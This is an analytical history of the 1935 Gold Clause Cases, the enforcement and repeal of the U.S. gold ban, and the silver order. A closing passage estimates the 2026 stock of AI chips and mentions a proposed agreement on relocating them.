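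Lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Norman v. B. & O. R. Co.*, the first of the 1935 Gold Clause Cases, estimated that at least $75 billion of debt carried gold clauses when Congress acted. That was more than sixteen times the country's monetary gold stock, so most creditors could never have collected in coin. Paying the equivalent value in paper would have cost debtors about $52 billion extra after the revaluation. The $914 million in coin and certificates returned by the end of January 1934 would have been worth about $630 million more at the new price. This difference in size is probably why the justices wrote so much more about bonds than about surrendered gold.

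### A railway coupon

*Norman* was a dispute over $15.60. The holder of a Baltimore and Ohio Railroad bond presented a $22.50 interest coupon that fell due on 1 February 1934, the day after the revaluation. The bond promised gold coin of the weight in force in 1930, so the holder asked for $38.10. The railway offered $22.50.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for five of the nine justices, agreed with the bondholder that the clause was meant to protect the lender if the dollar lost value, as it had. The bondholder still lost, because Congress could override the clause.

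Hughes based Congress's authority over money on several of its powers combined, including those to tax, borrow, regulate commerce and coin money. Private contracts about a subject that Congress controls have "a congenital infirmity", he wrote, because the parties always take the risk that Congress will later use its power. In his example, a railway promised a free pass in 1871 to someone who dropped a claim for damages. After Congress passed a railway law in 1906, the courts would no longer enforce the promise. Enforcing it would have let private parties reduce Congress's powers by signing contracts.

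The remaining question was whether gold clauses interfered with monetary policy. If creditors insisted on coin, they would compete for the gold that the Treasury was trying to collect. If they accepted extra paper dollars instead, debtors would owe more without earning more. Suppose a railway took $10 million a year in fares and owed $4 million a year in interest on gold bonds. The revaluation would raise its interest to almost $6.8 million, while its fares stayed the same. Hughes asked only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily or capriciously in concluding that this would damage the whole economy, and decided that it had not.

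Lawyers for the trustees of another railway's bonds replied that gold clauses left Congress free to devalue the dollar and only stopped it from putting the loss on lenders who had bargained for protection. Dam's *From the Gold Clause Cases to the Gold Commission* (1983) finds the Court's legal reasoning in *Norman* sound but its economics thin. Hughes showed that particular debtors would suffer, but some of them could have gone bankrupt without reducing the country's output or employment.

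The economist Randall Kroszner later found some support for Hughes in bond and share prices. Both rose for corporations when the Court upheld the resolution, although bondholders had just lost their claim to an extra 69%. Investors apparently preferred a smaller claim on a solvent company to a larger claim on a bankrupt one. Relief that the uncertainty was over may also explain some of the rise.

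*Norman* helped the gold programme mainly on the question of Congress's power. Hughes supposed that nobody would deny Congress the power to conserve the Treasury's gold, "insure its command of gold" and forbid exports. But his answer to the Fifth Amendment objection did not cover surrendered gold. He relied on older cases holding that the Amendment required payment for a direct appropriation, not for losses that a change in the law incidentally caused. When Congress cut the gold in the dollar by about 6% in 1834, for example, creditors lost the same share, and nobody thought Congress owed them compensation. A family that handed its coins to a bank had a much better claim that the government had directly appropriated its property.

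### Surrendered gold certificates

The claimant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nortz v. United States* (1935) owned $106,300 in gold certificates. On 17 January 1934, the last day for surrendering gold, Nortz presented them to the Treasury and asked for gold coin. The Treasury refused. To avoid the penalties, Nortz handed over the certificates under protest and received the same amount in currency not redeemable in gold. He then sued for another $64,334.07 in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, arguing that gold was worth at least $33.43 an ounce that day.

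His lawyers conceded that Congress could make people hand over their gold but argued that only a court could decide what payment was just. On the day he gave up his certificates, the government was paying $34.45 an ounce for newly mined American gold. The lawyers thought it absurd that gold in London and newly mined American gold should be worth more than $30 an ounce while gold that Americans already owned was worth $20.67.

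Hughes first found that the certificates were currency and promised dollars, not a weight of gold. He rejected a 1926 Treasury report's description of them as "mere 'warehouse receipts'" for gold, under which Nortz would have owned metal in storage.

He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Nortz had been entitled to gold coin. Even so, Nortz could not claim more than he would have had if the Treasury had given him the coin. He had no licence to hold gold, so he would have had to hand the coin straight back for the same number of paper dollars. He could not have exported it or sold it freely at home, so the London price had no bearing on what it was worth to him. Roosevelt had also not yet devalued the dollar on 17 January, and by law the currency Nortz received was still equal to gold dollars of the old weight.

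Nortz had therefore suffered no actual loss, and the Court of Claims had no authority to hear a case for nominal damages. That court had also asked the justices whether the compulsory exchange took property under the Fifth Amendment. Hughes called the question academic and left it unanswered.

### Is the no-loss argument circular?

At first sight, Chief Justice Hughes's reasoning in Nortz v. United States seems circular. Nortz complained that $20.67 was too little for an ounce of gold, and Hughes answered that an ounce was worth no more to Nortz because the government would have taken it for $20.67. If the Treasury had paid $1 an ounce, the same reasoning would apparently show that the owner had lost nothing.

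Nortz's lawyers made this objection with an example from the First World War, when the government requisitioned the entire output of many factories. They asked whether the government could have set its own price on the grounds that the owners were not allowed to sell to anyone else.

The comparison between certificates and coin is sound, since a claim to a coin cannot be worth more than the coin. But it does not show that Nortz was fairly paid, because an owner of coin would also have received $20.67 an ounce and might also have been underpaid. The Court still needed a reason why $20.67 was fair for the coin, other than that the government had chosen it.

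The best defence treats the export ban and the surrender as two separate steps. In the Philippine silver case, which Woolsey had also used, the Court had let a government ban the export of coins without paying their owners. It reasoned that because the law gives coins a value as money beyond that of their metal, their owners accept some limits on what they can do with them. The table applies this to an owner with 100 ounces of gold in coin, using Nortz's price.

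| Stage | What the owner could lawfully get for the coin | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Free to export | $3,343 | |
| Export and free dealing banned | $2,067, its face value as money | $1,276 |
| Surrendered for paper | $2,067 | None |

On this account, the export ban caused the whole loss, and the government owed nothing for the ban. The surrender then exchanged one kind of money for the same amount of another. The account also explains why $1 an ounce would have been too little. A $20 coin was still money with a face value of $20 after the export ban, so an owner paid $1 an ounce for it would have lost nearly all of that value. The coin's face value sets a minimum price, and the Treasury did not choose that value for the surrender.

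So the argument is not strictly circular, at least for coins. It is less convincing about fairness, because the two steps belonged to one programme and the government kept the gain. If Congress could ban every profitable use of something and then buy it at its remaining value, owners would have little protection for anything Congress can regulate. Hughes's reasoning avoids that result only because money has a face value. It fits a $20 coin well but not Frederick Campbell's gold bars, which had no face value and nobody had to accept in payment.

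The defence also leaves out the value of waiting. By 17 January Roosevelt had asked Congress for limits that would put gold at $34.45 an ounce or more. An owner allowed to keep gold coins, even with no right to sell or export them, might have hoped that the rules would one day change, but paper dollars offered no such chance.

In *Nortz*, the justices declined to say whether there had been a taking, although Hughes wrote that the only question Nortz presented was one of just compensation. Dam reads the case as one in which the government had admittedly taken property but owed only a controlled price for it. That describes the result fairly but makes the ruling sound more settled than it was.

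### The government's own bond

In *Perry v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that Congress had exceeded its powers but awarded the claimant nothing. Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond, issued in 1918 to help pay for the First World War, which promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value". The government called the bond for repayment in April 1934 and offered $10,000. Perry demanded $16,931.25, the value of the same weight of gold in devalued dollars.

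Hughes distinguished this promise from the railway's. Private parties cannot limit the powers of Congress by contract, but here Congress had used its own power to borrow to make a binding promise. If a later Congress could change the kind of dollar it owed, it could also change the number of dollars, and the government's credit would be "an illusory pledge". Hughes also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids questioning the validity of the public debt. The Joint Resolution was therefore unconstitutional as applied to federal bonds.

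That did not entitle Perry to $16,931.25, because a claimant for breach of contract can recover only the losses the breach caused. In Nortz, Hughes had reasoned that the dollar still had its old weight. The government had offered Perry payment after the revaluation, so here Hughes relied entirely on the restrictions on the gold market. Perry could not have exported gold coin or sold it freely, so its only value to him was what it would buy in the United States as money. He had not tried to show that the $10,000 had lost any buying power. Paying him another $6,931.25 would therefore be "an unjustified enrichment".

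This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the clause. Lenders had asked for gold to avoid arguing about how much a paper dollar would buy. Hughes upheld their right to that protection but then measured their loss in the buying power of paper dollars. Henry Hart, then a law professor at Harvard, thought the opinion one of the most baffling the Court had ever issued, and Dam calls its reasoning on damages "convoluted and suspect".

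Only four justices accepted all of Hughes's opinion in *Perry*. Harlan Stone cast the fifth vote against Perry. He agreed that Perry could recover nothing but thought the Court should have stopped there. He saw no benefit to Perry in hearing that he had "an inviolable right" when the Court was denying him any remedy. The four dissenters wanted to award damages. They agreed with Hughes that Congress could not cancel the promise, so eight of the nine justices thought the government had broken a binding promise.

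That refusal affected about $12 billion in federal gold-clause debt that was still outstanding when the Court heard the case. Honouring all of it at the new gold price would have cost about $8.3 billion, roughly three times the Treasury's gain from the revaluation.

| Case | What the claimant held | Offered or paid | Further sum claimed | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Norman* | Interest coupon on a railway bond | $22.50 | $15.60 | Congress could void private gold clauses |
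| *Nortz* | Surrendered gold certificates | $106,300 | $64,334.07 | Any gold coin would have had to go straight back at face value |
| *Perry* | Federal bond | $10,000 | $6,931.25 | The promise was binding, but the holder had shown no loss |

### The dissent

Justice James McReynolds wrote a single dissent for all the cases, joined by three colleagues. He objected to the payment. He did not dispute the government's power to demand gold, because nobody in these cases had challenged it. The Philippine case allowed Congress to keep coins in the country, he wrote, but it did not follow that Congress could make owners deliver their coins and "accept whatever was offered". His argument accepts the first step of the two-step defence of *Nortz* and rejects the second.

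McReynolds also thought the government was using its own laws to excuse its default. It had promised gold, then made it illegal for the creditor to hold gold, and now argued that the creditor had lost nothing by not receiving any. In his words, this made default "both easy and safe". The Treasury had issued more than $550 million in notes promising gold coin as late as 2 May 1933, the day after the deadline for surrendering gold.

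He also did not accept that the loss was hard to measure. In June 1934 Congress had authorised a payment of $23,862,750.78, from the Treasury's profit on gold, to the Philippine government, whose balances in American banks represented less gold after the revaluation. The payment is good evidence that officials could calculate a loss from the revaluation to the cent. It does not prove that Congress owed anything to Nortz or Perry, because Congress may have been acting out of generosity or political convenience.

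Finally, he worried that the majority had set no clear limit. If Congress could cut the dollar to about 15 grains of gold, it could cut it to one grain, wipe out most debts and record an enormous profit. Hughes's rule against arbitrary or capricious action might have stopped such an extreme cut, but Hughes did not say at what point the rule would apply.

### What the Court left open

After *Perry*, the government was still bound by its promise, and another bondholder might prove a loss. Stone had noted that Congress could withdraw the right to sue, since nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In August 1935 Congress barred claims for more than face value on federal gold-clause bonds, on American coin and currency, and on surrendered gold, except in suits begun before 1 January 1936. Hughes had written that such promises remained binding "upon the conscience of the sovereign"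 even without a remedy in court.

The law made it unlikely that the justices would ever answer the question they had avoided in *Nortz*. No Supreme Court ruling directly tested whether $20.67 an ounce was just compensation for surrendered coin or bars. Nortz had conceded that Congress could take the gold, so the justices heard no argument from him against that power. But they said that nobody could successfully challenge it, and would almost certainly have upheld it.

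*Nortz* did not settle the legal position of people who had obeyed the April order. Nortz had surrendered his certificates under the Treasury's orders of December 1933 and January 1934, which rested on section 11(n), so the Court did not have to decide whether Roosevelt had the power to demand gold in April 1933, which Woolsey had doubted. In 1939 the Court rejected another Fifth Amendment challenge to the Joint Resolution, but that case was about railway bonds with an option for payment in Dutch guilders.

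### Surrendered metal in the lower courts

In *Smith v. United States* (1938), a U.S. Court of Claims case, the claimant's loss was easy to see. Smith dealt in Canadian investments and had acquired $80,000 in gold coin in 1932 for that business. He surrendered it between 10 March and 14 April 1933 and received $80,000 in notes. He then needed gold in Canada and had to buy about 3,616 ounces from the mint there for $113,249.11, or just over $31 an ounce. He sued for the difference of $33,249.11.

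The court dismissed his claim, treating *Nortz* and *Perry* as having settled the question. It reasoned that Congress could lawfully make Smith deliver his gold, so he could not claim that this damaged him. This argument is weaker than Hughes's. The government owes just compensation when it lawfully takes property, so its power to take the gold could not settle how much it owed. The court also argued, more convincingly, that even if Smith had kept the coin, the export ban would have stopped him from taking it to Canada.

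The same court had already rejected a smaller claim in *Blanchard v. United States* (1938). Blanchard had acquired $2,500 in gold coin in January 1933 and kept it until March 1934, two months after the final deadline. He said a federal prosecutor had promised to have the coins sent directly to a Reserve Bank, to avoid publicity, and had broken the promise. The court held that the alleged promise did not change the price and that he was entitled to only $2,500.

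The largest of these claims came from a Swiss company, in the Second Circuit case *Uebersee Finanz-Korporation Aktien Gesellschaft v. Rosen* (1936). The company had acquired $1.25 million in $20 gold coins, weighing about two tonnes, on 27 February 1933 and stored them with the New York firm Ladenburg, Thalmann. The coins would have been worth more than $2.1 million in Switzerland.

The Attorney General had advised in May 1933 that the April order did not apply to foreign owners outside the United States, so the company did not have to surrender its coins that spring. But it could not get a licence to export them, and they were still in New York in May 1935, when the Treasury demanded them at face value. On 14 June, Ladenburg, Thalmann had begun loading the coins onto a truck for the Federal Reserve Bank when the company went to court to stop the delivery.

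The appeal court ruled against the company. It held that the Gold Reserve Act covered all gold in the country, whoever owned it, and that under *Nortz* the coins' face value would be "lawful compensation". This is as close as the appeal courts in these cases came to approving the old price for metal. But the company was asking the court to stop the delivery, not to decide how much the government should pay. The court also gave little reason of its own for thinking the price fair. It cited *Nortz* and repeated that the company could not sell the coins in the United States or export them.

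The no-loss argument is weakest for bullion, which has no face value, but the Second Circuit applied it to bullion too, in *British-American Tobacco Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1939). The tobacco company had asked the Reserve Bank for its bullion in late 1933, and the bank had refused. The court held that the company would have had to hand the bullion straight back, so the bank had done it no wrong by keeping it.

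One federal judge in Missouri took the opposite view of bullion. *Damages* (1937), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a dispute over a 99-year lease from 1890 that set the rent in pure gold. Each instalment was worth $6,000 at the old gold price and $10,158.75 at the new one. The tenant argued that the landlords would lose nothing by accepting $6,000, because the government had requisitioned bullion at the old price. The judge rejected this argument and treated bullion as ordinary property, which the government could take only if it paid just compensation.

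That remark helps owners less than it seems to, because the government was not the defendant and the judge was deciding what a tenant owed under a lease. On appeal, in *Emery Bird Thayer Dry Goods Co. v. Williams*, Judge Woodrough wrote in dissent that the case depended on the wording of the Joint Resolution and raised no question about the powers of Congress.

The owners lost all the suits over surrendered coin and the tobacco company's bullion. The judges mostly repeated the reasoning in *Nortz*, so the rule is less firm than it looks. If the no-loss argument is wrong for metal, most of these rulings are wrong too.

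### Did the justices retreat?

Roosevelt planned to resist if the Court ruled against him. Constituting America's *Gold Clause Cases (1935)* describes credible rumours that he would declare martial law and disband the Court. The attorney general privately advised him to appoint more justices immediately and demand a rehearing. The government's lawyers relied as much on the economic consequences of losing as on the law.

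Legal scholar Gerard Magliocca has studied the cases as an example of what officials do when law and necessity conflict, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Magliocca on the Gold Clause Cases* (2010). Baude (2015) replies that even the resistance Roosevelt proposed was roughly consistent with the Court's power to issue binding judgments. On that view, the justices were not simply choosing between giving way and facing a lawless president. They still had good reason to fear what would happen if the government lost.

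The traditional explanation is that the Court gave way to avoid a fight with Roosevelt. *Fool's Gold* (Long 2025) argues that Hughes was instead building a compromise between two hostile groups of justices. The result in *Perry* fits this well, since one group got a ruling that the promise was binding and the other got a ruling that the government need not pay. But Hughes may have wanted a compromise partly because he feared what would happen if the government lost, so both explanations can be true.

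The economist Sebastian Edwards called his 2018 book on the dispute *American Default*, and Law & Liberty's *Abandoning Gold and the Constitution?* likewise describes the events of 1933 to 1935 as a great debt default. "Default" fits the Liberty bonds, on which the government had promised gold but paid fewer dollars than that gold was by then worth, and it fits gold certificates nearly as well. It does not fit surrendered coins and bars, which the government had bought, not borrowed, and whose owners complained that the price was too low.

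The two complaints were hard to separate. The Treasury could have paid the extra $630 million for returned coin and certificates out of its profit on gold. But Nortz and Perry lost on the same view of damages, that gold's value to its owner depended only on what the law allowed the owner to do with it. If the justices had rejected that view to pay Nortz, they would have found it very hard to refuse the holders of $12 billion in government bonds.

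## 1934 to 1974: enforcement against the remaining holders, and repeal

People kept turning in gold to the banks after Morgenthau's deadline of 17 January 1934, but in ever smaller amounts. By the following January, the Treasury had received about $30 million in coin and $82 million in certificates under the December order (Treasury Department, 1935). Coin in circulation had fallen by $24 million in January 1934 alone, which leaves roughly $6 million in coin for the next eleven months. In the week ending 2 January 1935, people nationwide turned in $59,925 in coin, equivalent to about 3,000 $20 pieces.

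By 1934, people who still held gold coins illegally had kept them through three orders, and the metal was worth 69% more than the Treasury would pay them for it. The government kept the ban in force and took action against people it caught breaking it, but did not organise another collection.

### A permanent ban with licences

The Gold Reserve Act had turned a one-time collection into a permanent ban. The Treasury ran it through licences, which it could take away.

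David Baraban and his son Jacob, who ran a refining company, lost their licence to deal in scrap gold. They kept operating under a licence that Minnie Sarch, who had no role in the business, had obtained for them. Agents raided the business and found a hidden box of American and foreign gold coins, and prosecutors charged Baraban with conspiring to defraud the United States.

In 1935 the Justice Department told the Bureau of Investigation to stop investigating gold hoarding. According to the National Archives, all later correspondence went to the Secret Service, which was then part of the Treasury and spent much of its time catching counterfeiters. The Bureau had worked from lists of people who had withdrawn gold from banks, while the Secret Service was better placed to hear about people buying and selling it.

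Investigating gold violations later became a minor duty of the Secret Service. The Treasury Department's *1950 Report of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1950) lists violations of the Gold Reserve Act among the matters the Secret Service investigated, after forged cheques and valuables lost in government shipments. The improvements the report describes for that year mostly concern counterfeiting, which was more common than at any time since 1935.

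### Whom the government pursued

Gus Farber sold diamonds and jewellery in San Francisco. In the autumn of 1938 a man named Posner, acting for Morris Anolik, approached him about buying gold coins. Secret Service agents heard about it and told Posner they knew, and he then kept them informed as he negotiated. In February 1939 Farber bought thirteen $20 coins and resold them. The agents later arrested more than a dozen men in San Francisco, Oakland, San Jose and New York and seized about $24,000 in gold.

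Farber's coins had a face value of $260 and contained about $440 worth of gold. Morgenthau had refused to pay the new price for gold surrendered late, so a holder who went to a bank could expect only $20 for a coin containing $33.86 worth of gold. A dealer could offer a little more than the bank, ask no questions and still make a profit.

A jury convicted Farber of acquiring the coins without a licence. He appealed, arguing that the Gold Reserve Act had replaced the criminal penalties in section 5(b) with forfeiture and a fine of twice the gold's value. Judge Stephens held in *Farber v. United States* (1940) that both sets of penalties still applied. Section 5(b) punished deliberate violations. The Gold Reserve Act was meant to get gold into the government's hands, so even a careless owner could forfeit it. Farber also claimed that the agents had entrapped him, but Stephens found that they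 had discovered a deal already under way and let it proceed.

Louis Ruffino pleaded guilty to acquiring about 78.5 ounces of bullion in July 1939 in Sutter Creek, in California's gold-mining country. The bullion was an estimated 84% pure, so it contained about 66 ounces of gold, worth some $2,300. American gold coins were 90% pure, which suggests that this was raw gold from a mine rather than melted coins. The trial court sentenced him to six months in jail and a $500 fine, far below the maximum of ten years and $10,000.

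Ruffino argued on appeal that section 5(b) did not make it a crime to acquire gold. *Ruffino v. United States* (Healy, 1940) upheld the conviction because the August order prohibited acquiring gold without a licence and Congress had approved Roosevelt's orders through the Gold Reserve Act. That approval gave prosecutors a firm basis for prosecuting any violations committed after it.

Prosecutors charged both men with acquiring gold, not with keeping it. This was legally safer because Woolsey had objected to making owners give up what they already had. Acquisition was also easier to prove, since a sale involves a second person who may talk to the police, as Posner did. A family that leaves its coins in a drawer makes no transaction that anyone could report.

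The government also sued to keep gold it had seized, which it could do without a criminal conviction. *United States v. 98 $20 United States Gold Coins* (Maris, 1937) concerned $2,000 in coin seized in August 1934 from Israel Switt, a Philadelphia jeweller. Max Suderov, who had a licence to hold scrap gold, took 64 ounces to the government's own assay office in April 1934 to sell. The government tried to confiscate it in a suit before Judge Galston, which probably discouraged other people with doubtful gold from bringing it in.

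None of these cases was a prosecution of a household for keeping old savings. Court opinions are a skewed sample, because someone who quietly gave up a few coins to an agent had little reason to go to court. They are still fairly good evidence that the Secret Service focused on the gold trade.

### What counted as a rare coin

Collectors had an exemption from the start, and it outlasted the $100 allowance. The Treasury narrowed it at the end of 1933 and then widened it until it covered nearly every old coin.

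| Date of rule | Coins exempt from surrender or licensing |
|---|---|
| April 1933 | $100 in any gold coin or certificates, plus coins of recognised special value to collectors |
| 28 December 1933 | Coins of special value only, and no $2.50 pieces |
| 11 January 1934 | Up to four $2.50 pieces of the same date, design and mint as well, if part of a wider collection |
| 31 January 1934 | Anyone, not only a collector, may acquire and hold coins of special value |
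| July 1954 | Every gold coin minted before 5 April 1933 |
| 31 December 1974 | All gold coins |

The limit of four applied only to $2.50 pieces. As Numismatic News notes, a collector could apparently keep any number of rare coins in larger denominations.

Farber's trial raised the question of whether a buyer's motive mattered. Under the August order as amended, only collectors could trade rare coins without a licence, and only with each other. The Treasury regulation of 31 January 1934 did not limit this trade to collectors. Farber wanted the judge to tell the jury to acquit him if the coins had a recognised special value. The judge instead told them to acquit if the coins had that value and he had acquired them because of it, not solely for the gold, which meant that a dealer could commit a crime by buying a coin that a hobbyist could buy legally.

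A US attorney applied the exemption much more generously in 1941. *O. P. Eklund, Joseph Barnet and the Secret Service Gold Files* (Augsberger, 2006) describes a letter about two officials of the American Numismatic Association, the national society of coin collectors. Eklund had bought $1,000 in gold coins at face value, through an intermediary, from a mentally ill elderly woman who feared trouble with the government for having them. He sold them to Barnet at a $600 profit.

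The US attorney considered this a legitimate sale between collectors and declined to prosecute. But Barnet had paid $1,600 for coins containing about $1,693 worth of gold, so the price does not suggest that either man valued them for their rarity. The woman had nevertheless stayed frightened for seven years after the last deadline, and she received the same amount a bank would probably have paid her.

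The 1954 rule ended arguments of this kind for most coins. Farber's thirteen coins would have qualified if they were minted before the April order, as almost all $20 coins were. So would nearly all the American gold coins that people had hidden since 1933. After that, the ban mattered mainly for bars, raw gold and more recent foreign coins. In 1964 the Treasury let people own gold certificates again, though it would not redeem them in gold.

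### The 1933 double eagles

The government spent more than seventy years pursuing a handful of 1933 double eagles, which are $20 gold coins. The Mint began striking that year's double eagles on 15 March, nine days after the Treasury told it to pay out gold only under licence. It made 445,500 and issued none. Two went to the national coin collection, and the Mint was supposed to melt the rest.

The U.S. Mint (2002) counted ten 1933 double eagles ($20 gold coins) that got out of the Mint. The Secret Service seized or received nine of them in the 1940s and 1950s and had them destroyed. Investigators traced those nine to Israel Switt, the jeweller whose coins the government had seized in 1934. He admitted selling them but said he could not remember where he had got them, and by then it was too late to prosecute him.

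King Farouk of Egypt bought the tenth coin in 1944, with an export licence that the Treasury granted days before it discovered the theft. A coin that may have been Farouk's turned up in 1996, when agents arrested a British dealer in a New York hotel. Under a settlement, the government took ownership and allowed a public sale. The coin sold for $7.59 million in 2002, including $20 paid to the Treasury for its face value so that the Mint could issue it as money.

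Switt's family came forward with ten more coins in 2004 and handed them to the Secret Service, which kept them. A jury found in 2011 that they were stolen government property. An appeals panel awarded them to the family in 2015 because the government had missed a 90-day deadline to start a forfeiture case, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit says feds missed forfeiture deadline, awards gold coins worth $80M*. The full Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Langbord v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2016), with three judges dissenting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

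The government argued that the 1933 double eagles still belonged to the United States, whoever had them, because the Mint had never issued them. It did not claim them under the April order. In *United States v. Barnard* (1947), a federal district court in Tennessee had already found that one of the coins left the Mint unlawfully. The gold orders mattered because they explained why the Mint had issued none, as the Justice Department said when it won in 2016. According to Coin World's *Supreme Court declines 1933 double eagle case*, the government had cited the orders in this way since at least 1944. The Mint did issue some $10 coins in 1933 before the ban, and collectors can own those.

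Some coin experts reply that Switt could have lawfully swapped old gold for new double eagles at the Mint during March 1933. The cashier's daily records show no such payment, and the jury evidently did not believe this explanation.

This long pursuit is poor evidence of how the government treated ordinary holders. Unlike a $20 coin from 1924, each of these coins could be identified by its date, and its owner could get its full value only by selling it to collectors, who would notice the date.

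### The silver order

On 9 August 1934, six months after the revaluation, Roosevelt ordered owners to deliver silver. Executive Order 6814 was much like the April 1933 gold order, but it had a stronger legal basis and a different rule on price.

| | Gold, April 1933 | Silver, August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 5(b), which did not mention delivery | The Silver Purchase Act of June 1934, which let the President require delivery |
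| Payment per ounce | $20.67, the legal price | About 50 cents, close to the market price |
| Main exemptions | $100 in coin and certificates, rare coins, reasonable stocks for trades | Silver coins, finished articles, limited stocks for trades |
| Time to deliver | 26 days | 90 days |
| Place of delivery | Any Reserve Bank or member bank | A US mint |
| Delivered | $914 million in coin and certificates by January 1934, including March 1933 returns | Roughly 113 million ounces, for about $57 million |

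The Silver Purchase Act required the government to pay at least the silver's fair value at the time of the President's order, judged by recent market prices. Gold owners had no such guarantee. The Treasury still made a large profit, because it valued silver at about $1.29 an ounce when using it to back paper money. Heavy government buying then raised the market price to 81 cents by April 1935. A speculator who had surrendered silver at 50 cents missed a rise of about 62%, close to the 69% that gold owners missed. But the speculator had received the market price on the day, while gold owners complained partly that they had not been allowed a market.

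The silver order was also easier to carry out. It took mainly bars and left silver coins in circulation, where they remained until the 1960s. Investors and dealers kept many of the bars in commercial vaults, and the Treasury had given the Senate a list of large silver holders that spring. The government collected from a fairly small number of businesses and speculators, so the order is little evidence of whether households would give up silver.

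### Gold held abroad

For 27 years after the revaluation, Americans could still legally own gold in other countries. A wealthy investor could buy bars in London or Zurich and store them there.

Americans' purchases of gold abroad became a problem for the Treasury. It had promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce, and these purchases added to the demand it ultimately had to meet. The US gold stock fell from about $22.9 billion at the end of 1957 to $17.8 billion at the end of 1960, and in October 1960 the London price briefly reached about $40. On 14 January 1961, six days before leaving office, President Eisenhower prohibited Americans from holding gold abroad and gave them until 1 June to get rid of it.

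Owners could sell this gold abroad at the market price instead of delivering it to the government, so the order raised no compensation question like the one in *Nortz*. The order was also much harder to enforce. A New York bank had reported Campbell's bars, but a Swiss bank had no duty to report an American customer's gold to Washington.

In July 1962 President Kennedy tightened the rules on gold coins abroad, and for several years collectors needed a licence to import them. In 1969 the Treasury stopped requiring a licence for coins minted before 1934.

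### Legalisation

The ban had protected the government's gold while the government owed gold to others. In March 1968 Congress abolished the rule that Federal Reserve notes must have gold backing, and in August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign central banks. After that, an American who bought a gold bar no longer reduced a reserve that the Treasury needed to meet its obligations, so the ban no longer had a clear purpose.

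Supporters of legalisation also argued that people should be free to protect their savings from high and rising inflation. In 1973 Congress voted to end the ban but left the date to the President, who did not set one. In 1974 Congress set the date in a bill to fund the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries. The House had rejected an earlier version of the bill that January, so the gold provision probably helped to win votes for foreign aid. President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 14 August, and private ownership of gold became legal on 31 December.

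Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, had wanted a delay, partly because people might withdraw their savings to buy gold. They did not rush to do so. When the Treasury offered 2 million ounces at auction in January 1975, it sold only about 750,000.

Gold ended 1974 at more than $180 an ounce. A family that had hidden 100 ounces in 1933 could sell it openly for over $18,000, almost nine times the $2,067 it would have received for obeying the April order. Consumer prices had roughly quadrupled, so the gold would buy about twice as much as in 1933. Families that surrendered their gold could have invested the money for those 41 years, and shares would have done far better than gold.

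Legalisation did not restore gold clauses. Congress allowed them again in October 1977, for new contracts only.

### What is left of the 1933 powers

Roosevelt's use of section 5(b) in peacetime had depended on the national emergency he declared in March 1933. That emergency was still in effect in 1973, when a Senate committee pointed out that the country had been under a declared emergency for forty years, and Congress began to limit presidents' emergency powers.

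In December 1977 Congress restricted section 5(b) to wartime, when the President can still use it to regulate or prohibit the hoarding of gold and silver. For peacetime emergencies Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which left out the power over gold hoarding. The Act mainly covers foreign exchange and property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. A president could use it to freeze a foreign company's gold bars in New York, but not to make an American family give up its gold coins.

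In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the President's power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 Act does not include imposing tariffs. The case did not concern taking property, but the majority's approach resembles Woolsey's in 1933, when he held that a power to prohibit hoarding did not include a power to requisition gold. In both cases, the President had claimed a separate and more drastic power that Congress had not clearly given him.

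The Code of Federal Regulations' *Secret Service officers authorized to make seizures of gold* (1968) still lets every Secret Service agent seize gold held in breach of the Gold Reserve Act. It belongs to a group of rules, *Seizure and Forfeiture of Gold for Violations of Gold Reserve Act*, that was still in the Code in February 2026. Congress repealed the forfeiture section these rules enforce when it legalised private gold ownership, so an agent would have nothing to seize under them.

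Section 11(n) is a more serious remaining power. It never depended on an emergency and still appears to be in force, so on its face the Secretary of the Treasury could still demand everyone's gold. Under the 1974 law, no law then in effect may be read as prohibiting people from holding gold or dealing in it. An owner could argue that this overrode section 11(n), because people cannot go on holding gold they have to deliver. The government could answer, using Woolsey's distinction, that section 11(n) is a power to requisition gold, not to prohibit people from holding it. No court seems to have settled the point.

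Paying the owners would be harder than in 1933. Section 11(n) requires the government to pay an equivalent amount of other money, but the government still values its gold at $42.22 an ounce, while the market price was above $4,000 in January 2026. Hughes's argument in *Nortz* relied on the ban on exporting gold or selling it freely, and owners can now do both. To reuse that argument, the government would have to restore the ban, and section 5(b) lets the President do that only in wartime.

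## AI chips in 2026: the stock, its owners and the proposals to collect it

By early December 2026, no government or international agreement had required the owners of AI chips to give them up or move them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, have drafted an agreement that would require many owners to move their chips. How hard that would be depends on how many chips exist, who has them and whether anyone has kept track of them.

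### How many chips there are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, publishes the most complete public count of AI chips. It estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Newer chips do several times as much work as older ones, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

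Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The gap comes from its assumption that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. During that time the chip may be at a server assembler's factory or in a half-finished building, so collectors would have to search those places too.

The number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts a Blackwell B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s, so those 7 million chips equal about 11 million H100-equivalents.

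These figures are approximate. In most of Epoch's ranges, the high end is about double the low end, and the totals omit smaller chipmakers and include retired chips. Theoretical peak speed is also an imperfect guide to useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

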